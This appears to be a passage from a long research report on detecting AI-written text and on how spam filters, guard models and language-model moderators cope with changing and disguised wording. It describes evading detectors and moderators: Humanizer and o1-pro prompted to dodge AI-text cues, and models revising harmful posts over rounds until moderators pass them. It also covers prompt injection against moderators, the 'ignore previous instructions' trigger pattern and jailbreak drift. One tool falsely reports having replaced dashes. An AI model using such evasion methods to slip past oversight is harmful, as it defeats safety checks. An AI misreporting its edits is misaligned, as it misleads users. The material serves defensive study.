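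Liu had not planned to study editing, and a search through 15 characteristics can produce a strong result by chance. To check for this, Liu split the sites into random halves 500 times. Editing was the best predictor in the first half 97 per cent of the time, and it nearly always predicted the rise in the second half too.

Neither "delve" nor "intricate" became more common on Stack Exchange. The increase in marker words there came mostly from plainer ones such as "ensure", "crucial" and "furthermore", so markers from scientific papers can be poor cues elsewhere. Liu also used Kobak and colleagues' method to look for new markers in the answers, but it mostly found words from topics that had become popular, with "oxygen" and "egypt" near the top of one list. The method works for biomedical abstracts because there are millions of them and their topics change slowly.

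### Wikipedia's list becomes a set of instructions

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have compiled a public guide to the signs of AI writing. Besides vocabulary, it covers vague generalizations, exaggerated claims of importance and a promotional tone. According to the extracts in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), the guide describes patterns that editors saw in thousands of AI-generated texts on Wikipedia, and warns that some, especially those in punctuation and formatting, may not apply elsewhere. It says that language models use more dashes than nonprofessional writers do in the same kind of text, which is much narrower than claiming that a dash indicates AI.

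In January 2026 the technology site Ars Technica reported on Humanizer, an add-on for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that gives the model the Wikipedia guide as a list of things to avoid. A public list of cues can help people evade detection as well as spot AI writing, and the guide needed hardly any adaptation for this use.

In a small test for Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026), a journalist had Claude write about 50 words and then revise them with Humanizer. The tool correctly identified several of the listed signs but wrongly reported that it had replaced the dashes. The journalist thought the new version still sounded unnatural, and GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, rated it 100 per cent AI-written. One short passage can't show how well the tool works in general.

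### What experienced readers notice

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Microsoft had already tried a similar disguise in a larger experiment. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to read 300 magazine and newspaper articles, half written by journalists and half by AI. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, so readers could not use the topic to tell them apart.

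Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than guessing on the first 60 articles. They identified 57 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly suspected about half of the human ones, yet they rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average. They tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. Five readers who often used AI for writing identified 93 per cent of the AI articles in the same set and wrongly suspected about 4 per cent of the human ones.

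These five then judged the other 240 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one of the full 300. For the last set, Russell and colleagues turned the readers' own list of clues into a guide and told OpenAI's o1-pro model to write articles that would escape detection by someone following it. The majority still identified every article correctly, while some automatic detectors failed:

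| Who or what judged the articles | AI articles caught, GPT-4o without disguise | AI articles caught, o1-pro with disguise | Human articles wrongly flagged, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars, an open-source detector | 100% | 7% | 1.3% |

The readers mentioned vocabulary more than any other clue, in 53 per cent of all their explanations. They mentioned it in 42 per cent of their explanations for correct verdicts on disguised articles, compared with 57 per cent for undisguised articles by the same model. They also noticed repeated sentence patterns, quotations that sounded alike and a lack of surprise or humour. These features are harder to remove than a word because they run through the whole article.

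Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. Since o1-pro used both, this reader caught only 17 per cent of its ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. Informal language had misled the reader much as words typical of legitimate email, when added to spam, mislead a filter. Another reader wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the human articles in the final set as AI-written.

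The experiment was also easier than many real cases because every AI article came entirely from a model, whereas people often mix their own sentences with AI suggestions. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five experienced readers because they resembled the first, who had done almost perfectly. The models date from 2024, so the results don't show whether such readers can still recognise text from current models.

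### When people start to sound like AI

People may also pick up marker words from the AI text they read. According to Kosch and colleagues, a study by Yakura and colleagues found the same words becoming more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts. Yakura's team compared this rise with an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT and concluded that ChatGPT had caused the increase. Tech Brew reports that phrases typical of AI have also appeared in lawmakers' speech.

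This effect is harder to measure in written text. Liu found that part of the increase on Stack Exchange came from people who had posted before ChatGPT's release, but could not tell whether they had pasted in AI text or adopted the words themselves. Kobak and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two either.

A marker word becomes a weaker cue as people borrow it and newer models use it less. Suppose a word appears in 10 per cent of AI-written texts and 1 per cent of human ones, which gives it a log-odds weight of 2.30 towards "AI". If newer models use it in 4 per cent of their texts and people now use it in 2 per cent, the weight falls to 0.69. A reader who still treats the word as a sign of AI will wrongly accuse twice as many human writers and catch fewer than half as many AI texts.

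Russell and colleagues found that even their experienced readers sometimes mistook human writing for AI-written text. When these readers did so, they mentioned vocabulary in 31 per cent of their explanations, typically because the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

The number of false accusations also depends on how common AI writing is. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays. A teacher who judged them as accurately as the inexperienced readers would identify about 57 of the AI essays and accuse about 465 honest students. The least careful of the experienced readers caught 88 per cent of AI articles and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of human ones across the whole experiment. At those rates, a teacher would correctly accuse 88 students and wrongly accuse 108.

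By majority vote, the five readers wrongly flagged none of 150 human-written articles, but a true error rate of 2 per cent could still produce that result about one time in twenty. An error rate of 2 per cent would mean false accusations against 18 of the 900 honest students.

Automatic detectors don't remove the problem. Kosch and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its detector because of low accuracy, and that trained detectors can wrongly flag people who write in less standard varieties of English. Geng and Trotta found that the detector Binoculars gave similar scores to real abstracts and to versions that a model had revised.

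Tech Brew describes honest writers changing how they write to avoid looking like AI, for example by giving up dashes. If enough of them stop using a word or punctuation mark, it becomes a stronger sign of AI and riskier for anyone who keeps using it. A mistaken rumour on TikTok could make an ordinary word look more harmful in the same way.

Wikipedia's guide has a very short section on signs of human writing. One of the best signs, according to Tech Brew, is that the writer can explain their editorial choices. Checking this means talking to the writer, and it doesn't depend on which words are in fashion.

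## 2023–2026: language models as moderators

Since 2023, companies have used language models as moderators that check each post against a written policy. A model that can interpret both texts shouldn't need a list of banned words or fixed word weights, so changes in vocabulary should matter much less.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) promoted language models as moderators and said that they cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. Large platforms have since begun to adopt them. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that Meta was testing moderation tools built on language models. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times, such models have taken over half of all review requests from people at Meta. The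 company wants them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026.

### How a model applies a written policy

An ordinary classifier is not given the policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it has to infer the rule from labelled examples, and it can infer the wrong one.

A policy-reading moderator gets the rule directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input as one combined text:

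q = instruction + policy + post

The model then estimates P(violation | q), the probability that the post breaks the policy. One way to obtain this number is to ask whether the post is a violation and compare how strongly the model favours "yes" and "no" as its next word. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, works this way. If z(yes) and z(no) are the model's scores for the two answers, then

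score = z(yes) − z(no)

and the same formula as in naive Bayes converts this score into a probability. Unlike in naive Bayes, though, the effect of a word depends on the rest of the post and on the policy.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this, so a developer can see how it reached a decision. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied.

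For example, a video game forum might ban posts that explain how to cheat. A banned-word list containing "cheat" would block a player's complaint about cheaters and miss instructions that never use the word. A model that understood the policy would allow the complaint and block the instructions. If the forum decided to allow cheating in single-player games, its staff could add a sentence to the policy instead of relabelling thousands of posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that the model's instructions can also include examples of banned and permitted posts.

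Coded words are a harder test for language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the company's newer systems can understand rapidly changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. One early result it describes is that the systems detected a fake shop's website, which is little evidence of how well they understand coded words.

### Evidence that models read the policy

A model might seem to follow a policy while relying on familiar signs of abuse. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training a model on contradictory labels. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group. They labelled the same posts under every version.

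Suppose a post insults a group that half the policies protect. The post is a violation in half of its training examples, so its words alone give a 0.5 probability of a violation. The model must read the policy to find the right answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky had argued that balancing every combination of words would leave a classifier with nothing to learn, but here it can still learn from the policy.

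Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the finished model, CoPE, on posts and policy versions that they had kept out of training. They compared it with GPT-4o, which also read the policies, and with two moderation models that have fixed categories of harm:

| Model | F1 on hate speech, own test | F1 on hate speech, outside test | F1 on harassment, own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 91% | 84% | 73% |
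| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma | 80% | 82% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 83% | – |

CoPE has 9 billion parameters, which Chakrabarti and colleagues estimate is about 1 per cent of the size of the leading models. Its results on the first test are the best evidence here that a model can apply a policy it has not seen. However, the unseen policies were variations on those in its training data. A tool based on GPT-4 also produced most of the labels for training and testing, and people mainly reviewed posts that received different labels under two wordings of a policy. CoPE may therefore have learned some of that tool's tendencies.

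The four models scored within two points of one another on the outside test, whose labels came from other researchers. Reading the policy gave little advantage there, perhaps because the fixed models already classified hate speech by a standard close to the test's. All the texts in the study were in English.

OpenAI's own evaluation was stricter, because it gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 and 32.5 per cent for the model OpenAI had developed it from. Accuracy on any single policy would be higher. With five policies and independent errors, for instance, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time.

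OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every post is also slow and expensive, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model examines. If the smaller classifiers wrongly ignore a post, the policy-reading model never examines it, even though it might have classified the post correctly.

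### When the policy changes

The strongest claim for language models as moderators is that they can follow a new rule without new labels. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, tested this claim in *Case as Judge* on 50,000 of the platform's posts. The posts concerned hostility between men and women, and expert moderators had sorted them into four levels of risk. A revised policy with detailed exemptions then changed the correct level for 10,000 of the posts.

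The table gives the share of posts that each system labelled correctly, averaged over the four levels:

| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that read the policy | 50% | 46% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 77% | 66% |
| Vote among similar labelled posts | 84% | 83% |

The fine-tuned model lost 11 points. If the changed posts were typical of the rest, a model that kept giving its old answers would have scored between 61 and 66 per cent, so the fine-tuned model had apparently adapted very little.

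The policy-reading model lost only 4 points, but this doesn't prove that it followed the new rule. A model that was right half the time and did not adjust to the change would have scored between 40 and 50 per cent. Even after the change, the policy-reading model was 20 points behind the fine-tuned model, whose training was outdated. The policy-reading model was a medium-sized Qwen model, and a stronger one might have applied the policy better.

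The third system, which Lu and colleagues developed, finds the 16 most similar posts in a library and uses their labels to classify a new post. It adapted well to the new policy because its operators had updated the library's labels, so people still had to work out what the policy meant for old cases.

A smaller experiment suggests that a model's output can change with the policy even if the model doesn't capture the distinction behind the change. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed slurs were not a violation. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because the model had become more lenient overall. When they gave other models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, Gemma 2 corrected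 more errors than it introduced, while Llama 3 generally introduced more than it corrected.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a written policy can't guarantee consistent moderation by itself. A model receives other instructions too, and its developer may have given some of them priority over the policy. A post can also contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Simple spam filters didn't have this weakness, because they only counted words.

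### Testing moderators with revised posts

None of these experiments let a writer respond to the moderator. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) did, in an adaptive test of 13 language models. The test started with 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts covered five subjects: pornography, abuse, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that directs people elsewhere. Moderation experts recorded what each post really meant.

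Jian and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, grouped the posts by meaning and wording into 229 clusters. A language model then revised each cluster over 12 rounds in response to the moderator's verdicts. It had to find changes that worked for the cluster as a whole.

A revised post could get through because it no longer meant anything harmful. To exclude such cases, the same language model also compared each revision with the original and scored how well the harmful meaning survived. A revision counted as a miss only if the moderator passed it and it scored at least 0.5.

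For the seven leading models, Jian and colleagues also measured how many of the original posts each one missed without any revision:

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Missed after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
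| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

In the first column, the leading models caught about 62 per cent of posts that had got past a platform's moderation. After the revisions, the same models with the same instructions missed more than twice as many posts, so a test on fixed texts can be misleading. Most of the increase in missed posts came in the early rounds.

The moderators did best on abuse, where they missed an average of 62.5 per cent of the revised posts, and worst on pornography, where they missed 91.7 per cent. In 139 of the 229 clusters of posts, the average miss rate was above 80 per cent.

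The other six moderators were small models, and they missed 91.2 per cent on average. Three were versions that Jian and colleagues had fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. Fine-tuning lowered one model's miss rate from 92.2 to 89.1 per cent, left another's almost unchanged and raised the third's from 90.6 to 92.5 per cent. The posts covered the same five subjects, but they didn't change in response to the model. Lowd and Meek's retraining had worked much better because their filters learned from messages with the same added words as the test messages.

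The revised posts also worked against moderators that had not been used in the revision. Jian and colleagues took posts revised against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them to the other two. Those two missed between 49 and 55 per cent of the posts, compared with 72 to 77 per cent for the original target. The models therefore share many weaknesses, and switching from one to another would give only partial protection.

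### How far to trust the 80 per cent figure

The result depends heavily on which model revises the posts. When Jian and colleagues used two other models as revisers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate fell from 73.0 per cent to 39.9 per cent with one and 12.3 per cent with the other. The 39.9 per cent is only about three points above Gemini's miss rate for the original posts, so 12 rounds of revision by that model achieved little. The model with the 12.3 per cent result mostly refused, added warnings or wrote text that complied with the rules. The experiment included no human writers, and a skilled person might do better or worse than any of the three models.

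The judge of whether a revised post kept its harmful meaning was also a model. To check its judgements, people read 438 revised posts that had passed moderation. They found the harmful meaning in 84 per cent of the posts that the model had counted as harmful and in 77 per cent of those that it had not. The model's score was therefore a weak predictor of what a reader would understand.

Jian and colleagues conclude that their miss rates are a conservative lower bound, because the model did not count many posts that people could still understand. But it also counted some that people considered harmless. If the same proportions hold for the seven leading moderators, people would have found a harmful meaning in 67 to 83 per cent of all the revised posts. The true rate could be lower than 80.3 per cent, though still far above the 38.4 per cent for the original posts.

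All the texts were in Chinese, which writers can disguise in different ways from alphabetic text. Jian and colleagues chose posts that had already evaded moderation, so neither miss rate applies to harmful posts in general. The seven leading models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The test also contained no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have had a perfect score.

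### Being understood and being detected

If a writer disguises a message too heavily, readers will no longer understand it. The spam models of 2004 represented this as a penalty whose size the researcher had to guess. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure the effect by altering sentences step by step and recording when a model could no longer detect them and when it could no longer identify the original words.

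One study used 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. A researcher altered every sentence in seven ways, at five increasing levels, to produce 700 variants. Seven language models then had to say whether a sentence contained misinformation (the detection test) and reconstruct its original words (the meaning test).

Fillies and colleagues expected both abilities to decline along an S-shaped logistic curve. For understanding, the curve is

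share understood = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

where d is the number of altered words and α controls how steeply understanding falls. At d = β, half of the meaning has been lost. A second curve of the same form describes detection. If the midpoint for detection comes first, there is a range in which readers understand a message that the moderator misses. If the midpoint for understanding comes first, a message that is disguised well enough to pass will usually have lost its readers.

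With more coded words, GPT-4o-mini lost the meaning of messages before it stopped detecting them. The curve for meaning reached its midpoint at 0.85 coded words, and the detection curve reached its midpoint at about 2.7. With one coded word, correct reconstruction fell to about 40 per cent, while the detection curve was still at about 93 per cent. If the two results were independent, only about 3 per cent of such messages would have been understood but not detected.

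Another table in the paper gives the same model's detection midpoint as 3.7, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. With either figure, the midpoint for meaning came before the midpoint for detection in all seven models when the sentences contained coded words.

The models could detect misinformation even when they could not fully decode it, because the other words in the sentence still revealed it. Those words would help less if the coded word were the only objectionable part of a post, such as a company's name replacing a slur in an ordinary sentence.

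The trade-off was less clear for other kinds of alteration. Simple respellings, which could defeat early spam filters, had little effect on detection. But with some alterations, detection failed while the model could still reconstruct most of the words. As alterations increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and understanding in 33. The logistic curve fitted some combinations very poorly.

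No people took part in the meaning test, so it can't show when human readers would have stopped understanding. A community that already uses a coded word doesn't have to work out its meaning from the sentence, so its midpoint would be much higher than that of a model seeing the word for the first time. The pass mark was also strict, since the model had to reproduce the original wording almost exactly. A reader might understand the message without being able to do that.

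This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In the Chinese test, most of the revised posts that passed still made sense to people. Their writers started from disguises that real users had invented for real audiences, while Fillies and colleagues used sentences not written for any particular community. Neither study shows how many ordinary users would understand a post that a good moderator misses.

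### Harmless text with alarming words

A moderator that blocks posts more readily can catch more disguised ones, but it will also block more harmless ones. The best evidence about these false alarms comes from guard models, which screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Many are language models fine-tuned for this task.

*InjecGuard* (2024) found that some guards against prompt injection relied on single words to detect attacks. Attackers often tell a model to "ignore" its earlier instructions, so two well-known guards had learned to treat an innocent sentence containing "ignore" as an attack. To measure the problem, the paper introduced NotInject, a collection of harmless requests with one, two or three such trigger words.

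Newer guards do much better on this test, but several still react to the words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports these rates of false alarms:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |

The percentages imply about 113 requests in each group, so Qwen3Guard's 3.54 per cent is four mistakes. Granite's increase from two mistakes to twelve is harder to attribute to chance. A guard that rarely flags anything could also avoid false alarms, so ShieldGemma's perfect score doesn't prove that it can distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

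Harmless requests that sound harmful as a whole cause more trouble than single words. On a public collection of such requests, *Exstill* (2026) found that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 per cent. The competing guard that the paper promotes flagged 9.8 per cent. Since gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a written policy, these results suggest that such reasoning doesn't prevent false alarms.

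WildGuard did worst in Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs. It flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so on these posts it did no better than a list of banned words. Its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts, and it could not take a new policy into account.

Guard models that overreact to alarming words can also miss harmful requests that don't contain them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared milder and blunter wordings of 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 per cent of the mildest versions and 94 per cent of the bluntest.

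## How operators keep classifiers working as words change

The oldest defence against changing words is to retrain the classifier on recent texts. Lowd and Meek showed in a 2005 experiment that this can work, although a filter that keeps learning from incoming mail can also learn from an attacker's messages. Retraining needs a steady supply of correct labels, which come late because people don't read and report their mail immediately.

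Cormack (2006), in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, measured how late labels affected spam filters from nine groups in public trials. The filters classified four collections of email in date order, about 164,000 messages in all. In one version of the trial, a filter learned the correct label immediately after classifying each message. In the other, it learned the label several days later, after 500 to 1,000 more messages on average. With a few exceptions, the filters did worse when the labels were late.

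An operator who retrains on a fixed monthly schedule also pays for new labels even when nothing has changed, and may take a month to respond to a change.

### Retraining when classifiers disagree

Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, looked for a way to tell, without labelling anything, when a classifier needed retraining. They worked on spam blogs, which mix advertisements or links with text copied from other sites. They used an ensemble, a group of classifiers that decide together. Each classifier examined a different feature of a blog, such as its words, outgoing links or HTML tags (the codes that format a web page).

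A spammer is unlikely to change all these features at once. If new wording misleads the word classifier but not the tag classifier, the two will start to disagree. The operator can therefore track

agreement = blogs that both classifiers label the same way / all blogs

and retrain when it falls. The word and tag classifiers agreed on 76 per cent of blogs from 2005 but only 69.5 per cent of blogs from 2006. Chinavle and colleagues set the alarm at 95 per cent of the original figure, or about 72 per cent.

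They then ran an ensemble of five classifiers on 1,500 blogs from 2006 and checked how well the classifiers agreed after every 100 blogs. Without retraining, the ensemble was 93 per cent accurate. Retraining only the classifier that disagreed most with the others raised accuracy to 94.9 per cent, with about seven retrainings. Retraining all five at every check raised it to 95.1 per cent, with 65 retrainings. Both methods used the ensemble's own predictions as the new labels. With correct labels, the 65 retrainings raised accuracy to 96.4 per cent.

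The saving in effort was large, but the test was mild. The 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already filtered out some spam, and the 2006 blogs did not, so part of the fall in agreement may be due to the blogs' source rather than their date.

Classifiers in an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) notes that high agreement may hide a change that has affected most of them. An operator needs at least a few labelled texts to rule this out.

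Sethi and Kantardzic tried to stop adversaries from misleading every classifier at once by dividing the features between two models. One classifies the texts, so an adversary can test messages against it. The other stays hidden and is used only to detect attacks. When the system first finds signs of an attack, it requests labels from people. Because the visible model can't use the features reserved for the hidden one, it may be less accurate on ordinary texts.

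### Letting a classifier label its own training data

Chinavle and colleagues' ensemble was trained partly on its own output. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how far an operator can take this approach. Their detector looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The data covered ten months of 2023 and contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

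Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. They also tried retraining it every week, using its own predictions as labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, the detector caught 95.8 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining and 99.7 per cent with it. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

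But the detector needed a good start. When it began with one week of correct labels instead of a month, teaching itself helped much less. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught when the detector flagged 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts:

| Retraining | With correct labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
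| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

Waiting two months made almost no difference when the labels were correct, but it removed the whole benefit when the detector generated the labels itself. By then, the prompts it was labelling already differed too much from its training data.

The data changed slowly partly because of how Piet and colleagues built it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers drew at random, weighted by their popularity on a website, and combined with different harmful requests. Many templates therefore reached the detector repeatedly. The detector caught only 9 per cent of one kind of machine-generated jailbreak that was absent from the data, and 12 per cent of another.

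Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not react to the detector. Graham-Cumming's 2006 poisoning attack worked only because the filter learned from its own classifications, and a detector that trains itself this way has the same weakness.

### Monitoring for harm as well as vocabulary

The overall vocabulary of a site can stay much the same while one kind of abuse grows. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, therefore combined five monitors, each of which compares recent comments with older ones:

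| Monitor | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Overall language | Frequencies of short sequences of characters |
| Attacks on identity groups | How many comments attack a group, and how severely |
| Uncertainty | How close the classifier's probabilities are to 0.5 |
| Predicted toxicity | The average probability of "toxic" and the share of comments flagged |
| Missed toxicity | The share of all comments that are toxic but pass |

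If any monitor crosses its threshold, the system updates the classifier with 800 recent comments. Of these, 280 are toxic comments that the classifier would probably miss, 200 are similar comments about identity groups, 200 are harmless comments that it would probably flag, and 120 are borderline. The update takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

Xin and colleagues tested the system on later comments from the collection it had learned from, and on DynaHate, a different collection that people had written to fool classifiers. They compared the chosen comments with 800 random ones, half of them toxic. The false alarm rates below follow from the recall and accuracy that they published:

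| Test and update | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments, no update | 84.5% | 22% |
| Later comments, random update | 85.0% | 20% |
| Later comments, chosen update | 87.8% | 21% |
| DynaHate, no update | 71.1% | 63% |
| DynaHate, random update | 81.7% | 70% |
| DynaHate, chosen update | 85.2% | 71% |

The chosen examples reduced misses on the later comments without adding false alarms. On DynaHate, the updated classifier flagged most comments, hateful or not, so few sites could use it.

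Much of the apparent gain on DynaHate may come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues set the updated classifiers' thresholds on recent labelled comments, aiming to catch 85 per cent of the toxic ones, but left the old classifier with a threshold set on old data. Both kinds of update had this advantage, so comparing them with each other is fairer. Updating on the chosen examples did better by about three percentage points in each test.

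The monitor for overall language raised no alert for the later comments or for DynaHate, a different collection. It measured changes of 0.08 and 0.28, respectively, against a threshold of 0.30. A lower threshold would have flagged DynaHate. The later comments are better evidence for separate monitors, because the share of comments attacking identity groups had risen by 3.25 percentage points while the overall language had changed little.

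The update also needs more than 800 labels, because someone must know which comments are toxic before they can find the ones the classifier would miss. For DynaHate, Xin and colleagues had 3,000 labelled comments, half for setting the threshold and half for choosing the examples. The monitor for missed toxicity needs labels too. The researchers suggest that on a live site it could use delayed reviews or weaker signs of risk.

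Concentrating on difficult examples can backfire if nobody checks the labels, because a classifier's own labels are least reliable on the texts it finds difficult. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about, using its own labels, it caught 97.8 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8 per cent when retrained on all the data and 98.0 per cent with no retraining.

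### Reading through altered spellings

All these methods respond after the wording has changed. A developer can also build a classifier whose results barely change when spellings are slightly altered. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022), Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues tried this at Facebook on "engagement bait", posts that beg readers for likes or comments.

Many classifiers represent each word as a vector. Bhalerao and colleagues' method first cleans the text by replacing look-alike symbols with ordinary letters and removing characters inserted between letters. It then measures how similar a word's spelling is to each word in a fixed list of about 385. A small neural network, trained on which words occur near one another, turns these similarities into the word's vector. Changing one letter changes the similarities slightly, so the vector moves slightly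 too.

The test randomly altered almost every word in the posts. The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen bait post higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| New method, with cleaning | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| FastText, without cleaning | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| FastText, with cleaning | 0.763 | 0.723 |
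| BERT, without cleaning | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT, with cleaning | 0.714 | 0.649 |

FastText is an older method that builds a word's vector from the sequences of letters in it. When both methods used the same cleaning, FastText did better than the new method on both ordinary and altered posts. The new method lost slightly less accuracy when the spelling changed, but it started so much lower that it still did worse. In their abstract, Bhalerao and colleagues compare the new method after cleaning with FastText without it, so the new method appears worse on ordinary posts but better on altered ones.

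The cleaning rules were more useful and did not measurably reduce performance on the original posts. Training FastText on a mix of original and altered posts helped much less, raising its score on altered posts from 0.635 to 0.649.

Cleaning rules cover only the alterations that someone has thought of. Tolerance for misspelling is also limited, because a classifier that treated every similar spelling as the same word would confuse unrelated words. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary entries that differ from "like" by a single character. Neither approach helps with ordinary words used as code.

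A method that decodes altered spellings also works on text from people with good reasons to alter them. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that some groups change their spelling to avoid surveillance by repressive governments.

### Training on near-misses

Operators can also make a classifier less dependent on incidental words by training it on pairs of nearly identical texts with different labels. Suppose a site bans false medical claims, and most of the banned advertisements in its training data are for herbal tea. A word-based classifier will learn "tea" as a cue. The operator could take the banned line "this tea cures diabetes" and add an acceptable version, "this tea suits people with diabetes". In this pair, "tea" and "diabetes" occur once under each label, so the pair gives them no weight and the classifier has to separate the two lines by the words that make the claim.

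Writing such pairs by hand is slow. Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Disarming Strategic Text*, automated the work in three steps. First, several language models mark the words that break the policy, and the system accepts a passage when they agree. Second, it rewrites that passage to comply with the policy. Third, it classifies the new text and keeps it only if the label has changed.

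On advertisements and toxic comments, the extra examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, by up to 6.3 points. The proportion of rewritten texts at which the benefit peaked differed between tasks, so an operator has to find it by testing.

Earlier work supports this. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) trained logistic regression and BERT to recognise sentiment, sexism and hate speech. Models that learned from edited examples did better on texts from other collections and relied less on spurious cues. For sexism, editing the sexist content itself was enough, while hate speech needed a more diverse set of changes.

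Near-misses can train a classifier to ignore irrelevant words, but only in texts that the rewriter understands. If none of the language models recognises a coded word, they can't mark or replace it. They may well all miss the same word, since the leading models in the Chinese moderation test shared many weaknesses.

### Evidence that isn't in the text

A sender can easily change a word but has much more trouble changing how other people behave. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system built around that difference. The system detects fake and hijacked accounts using more than 20,000 features, many of them taken from an account's friends and their friends. For example, an attacker decides how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its friends send.

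An attacker could try to blend in by befriending real people. Doing this on a large scale takes a lot of resources, and many of those people would reject the friend requests. Other systems can detect those rejections.

Labels were scarce here too. Facebook already had simple rules that caught some abusive accounts, and Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on the many rough labels these rules produced. They then used a smaller set of labels from human reviewers to train the final classifiers for each kind of abuse.

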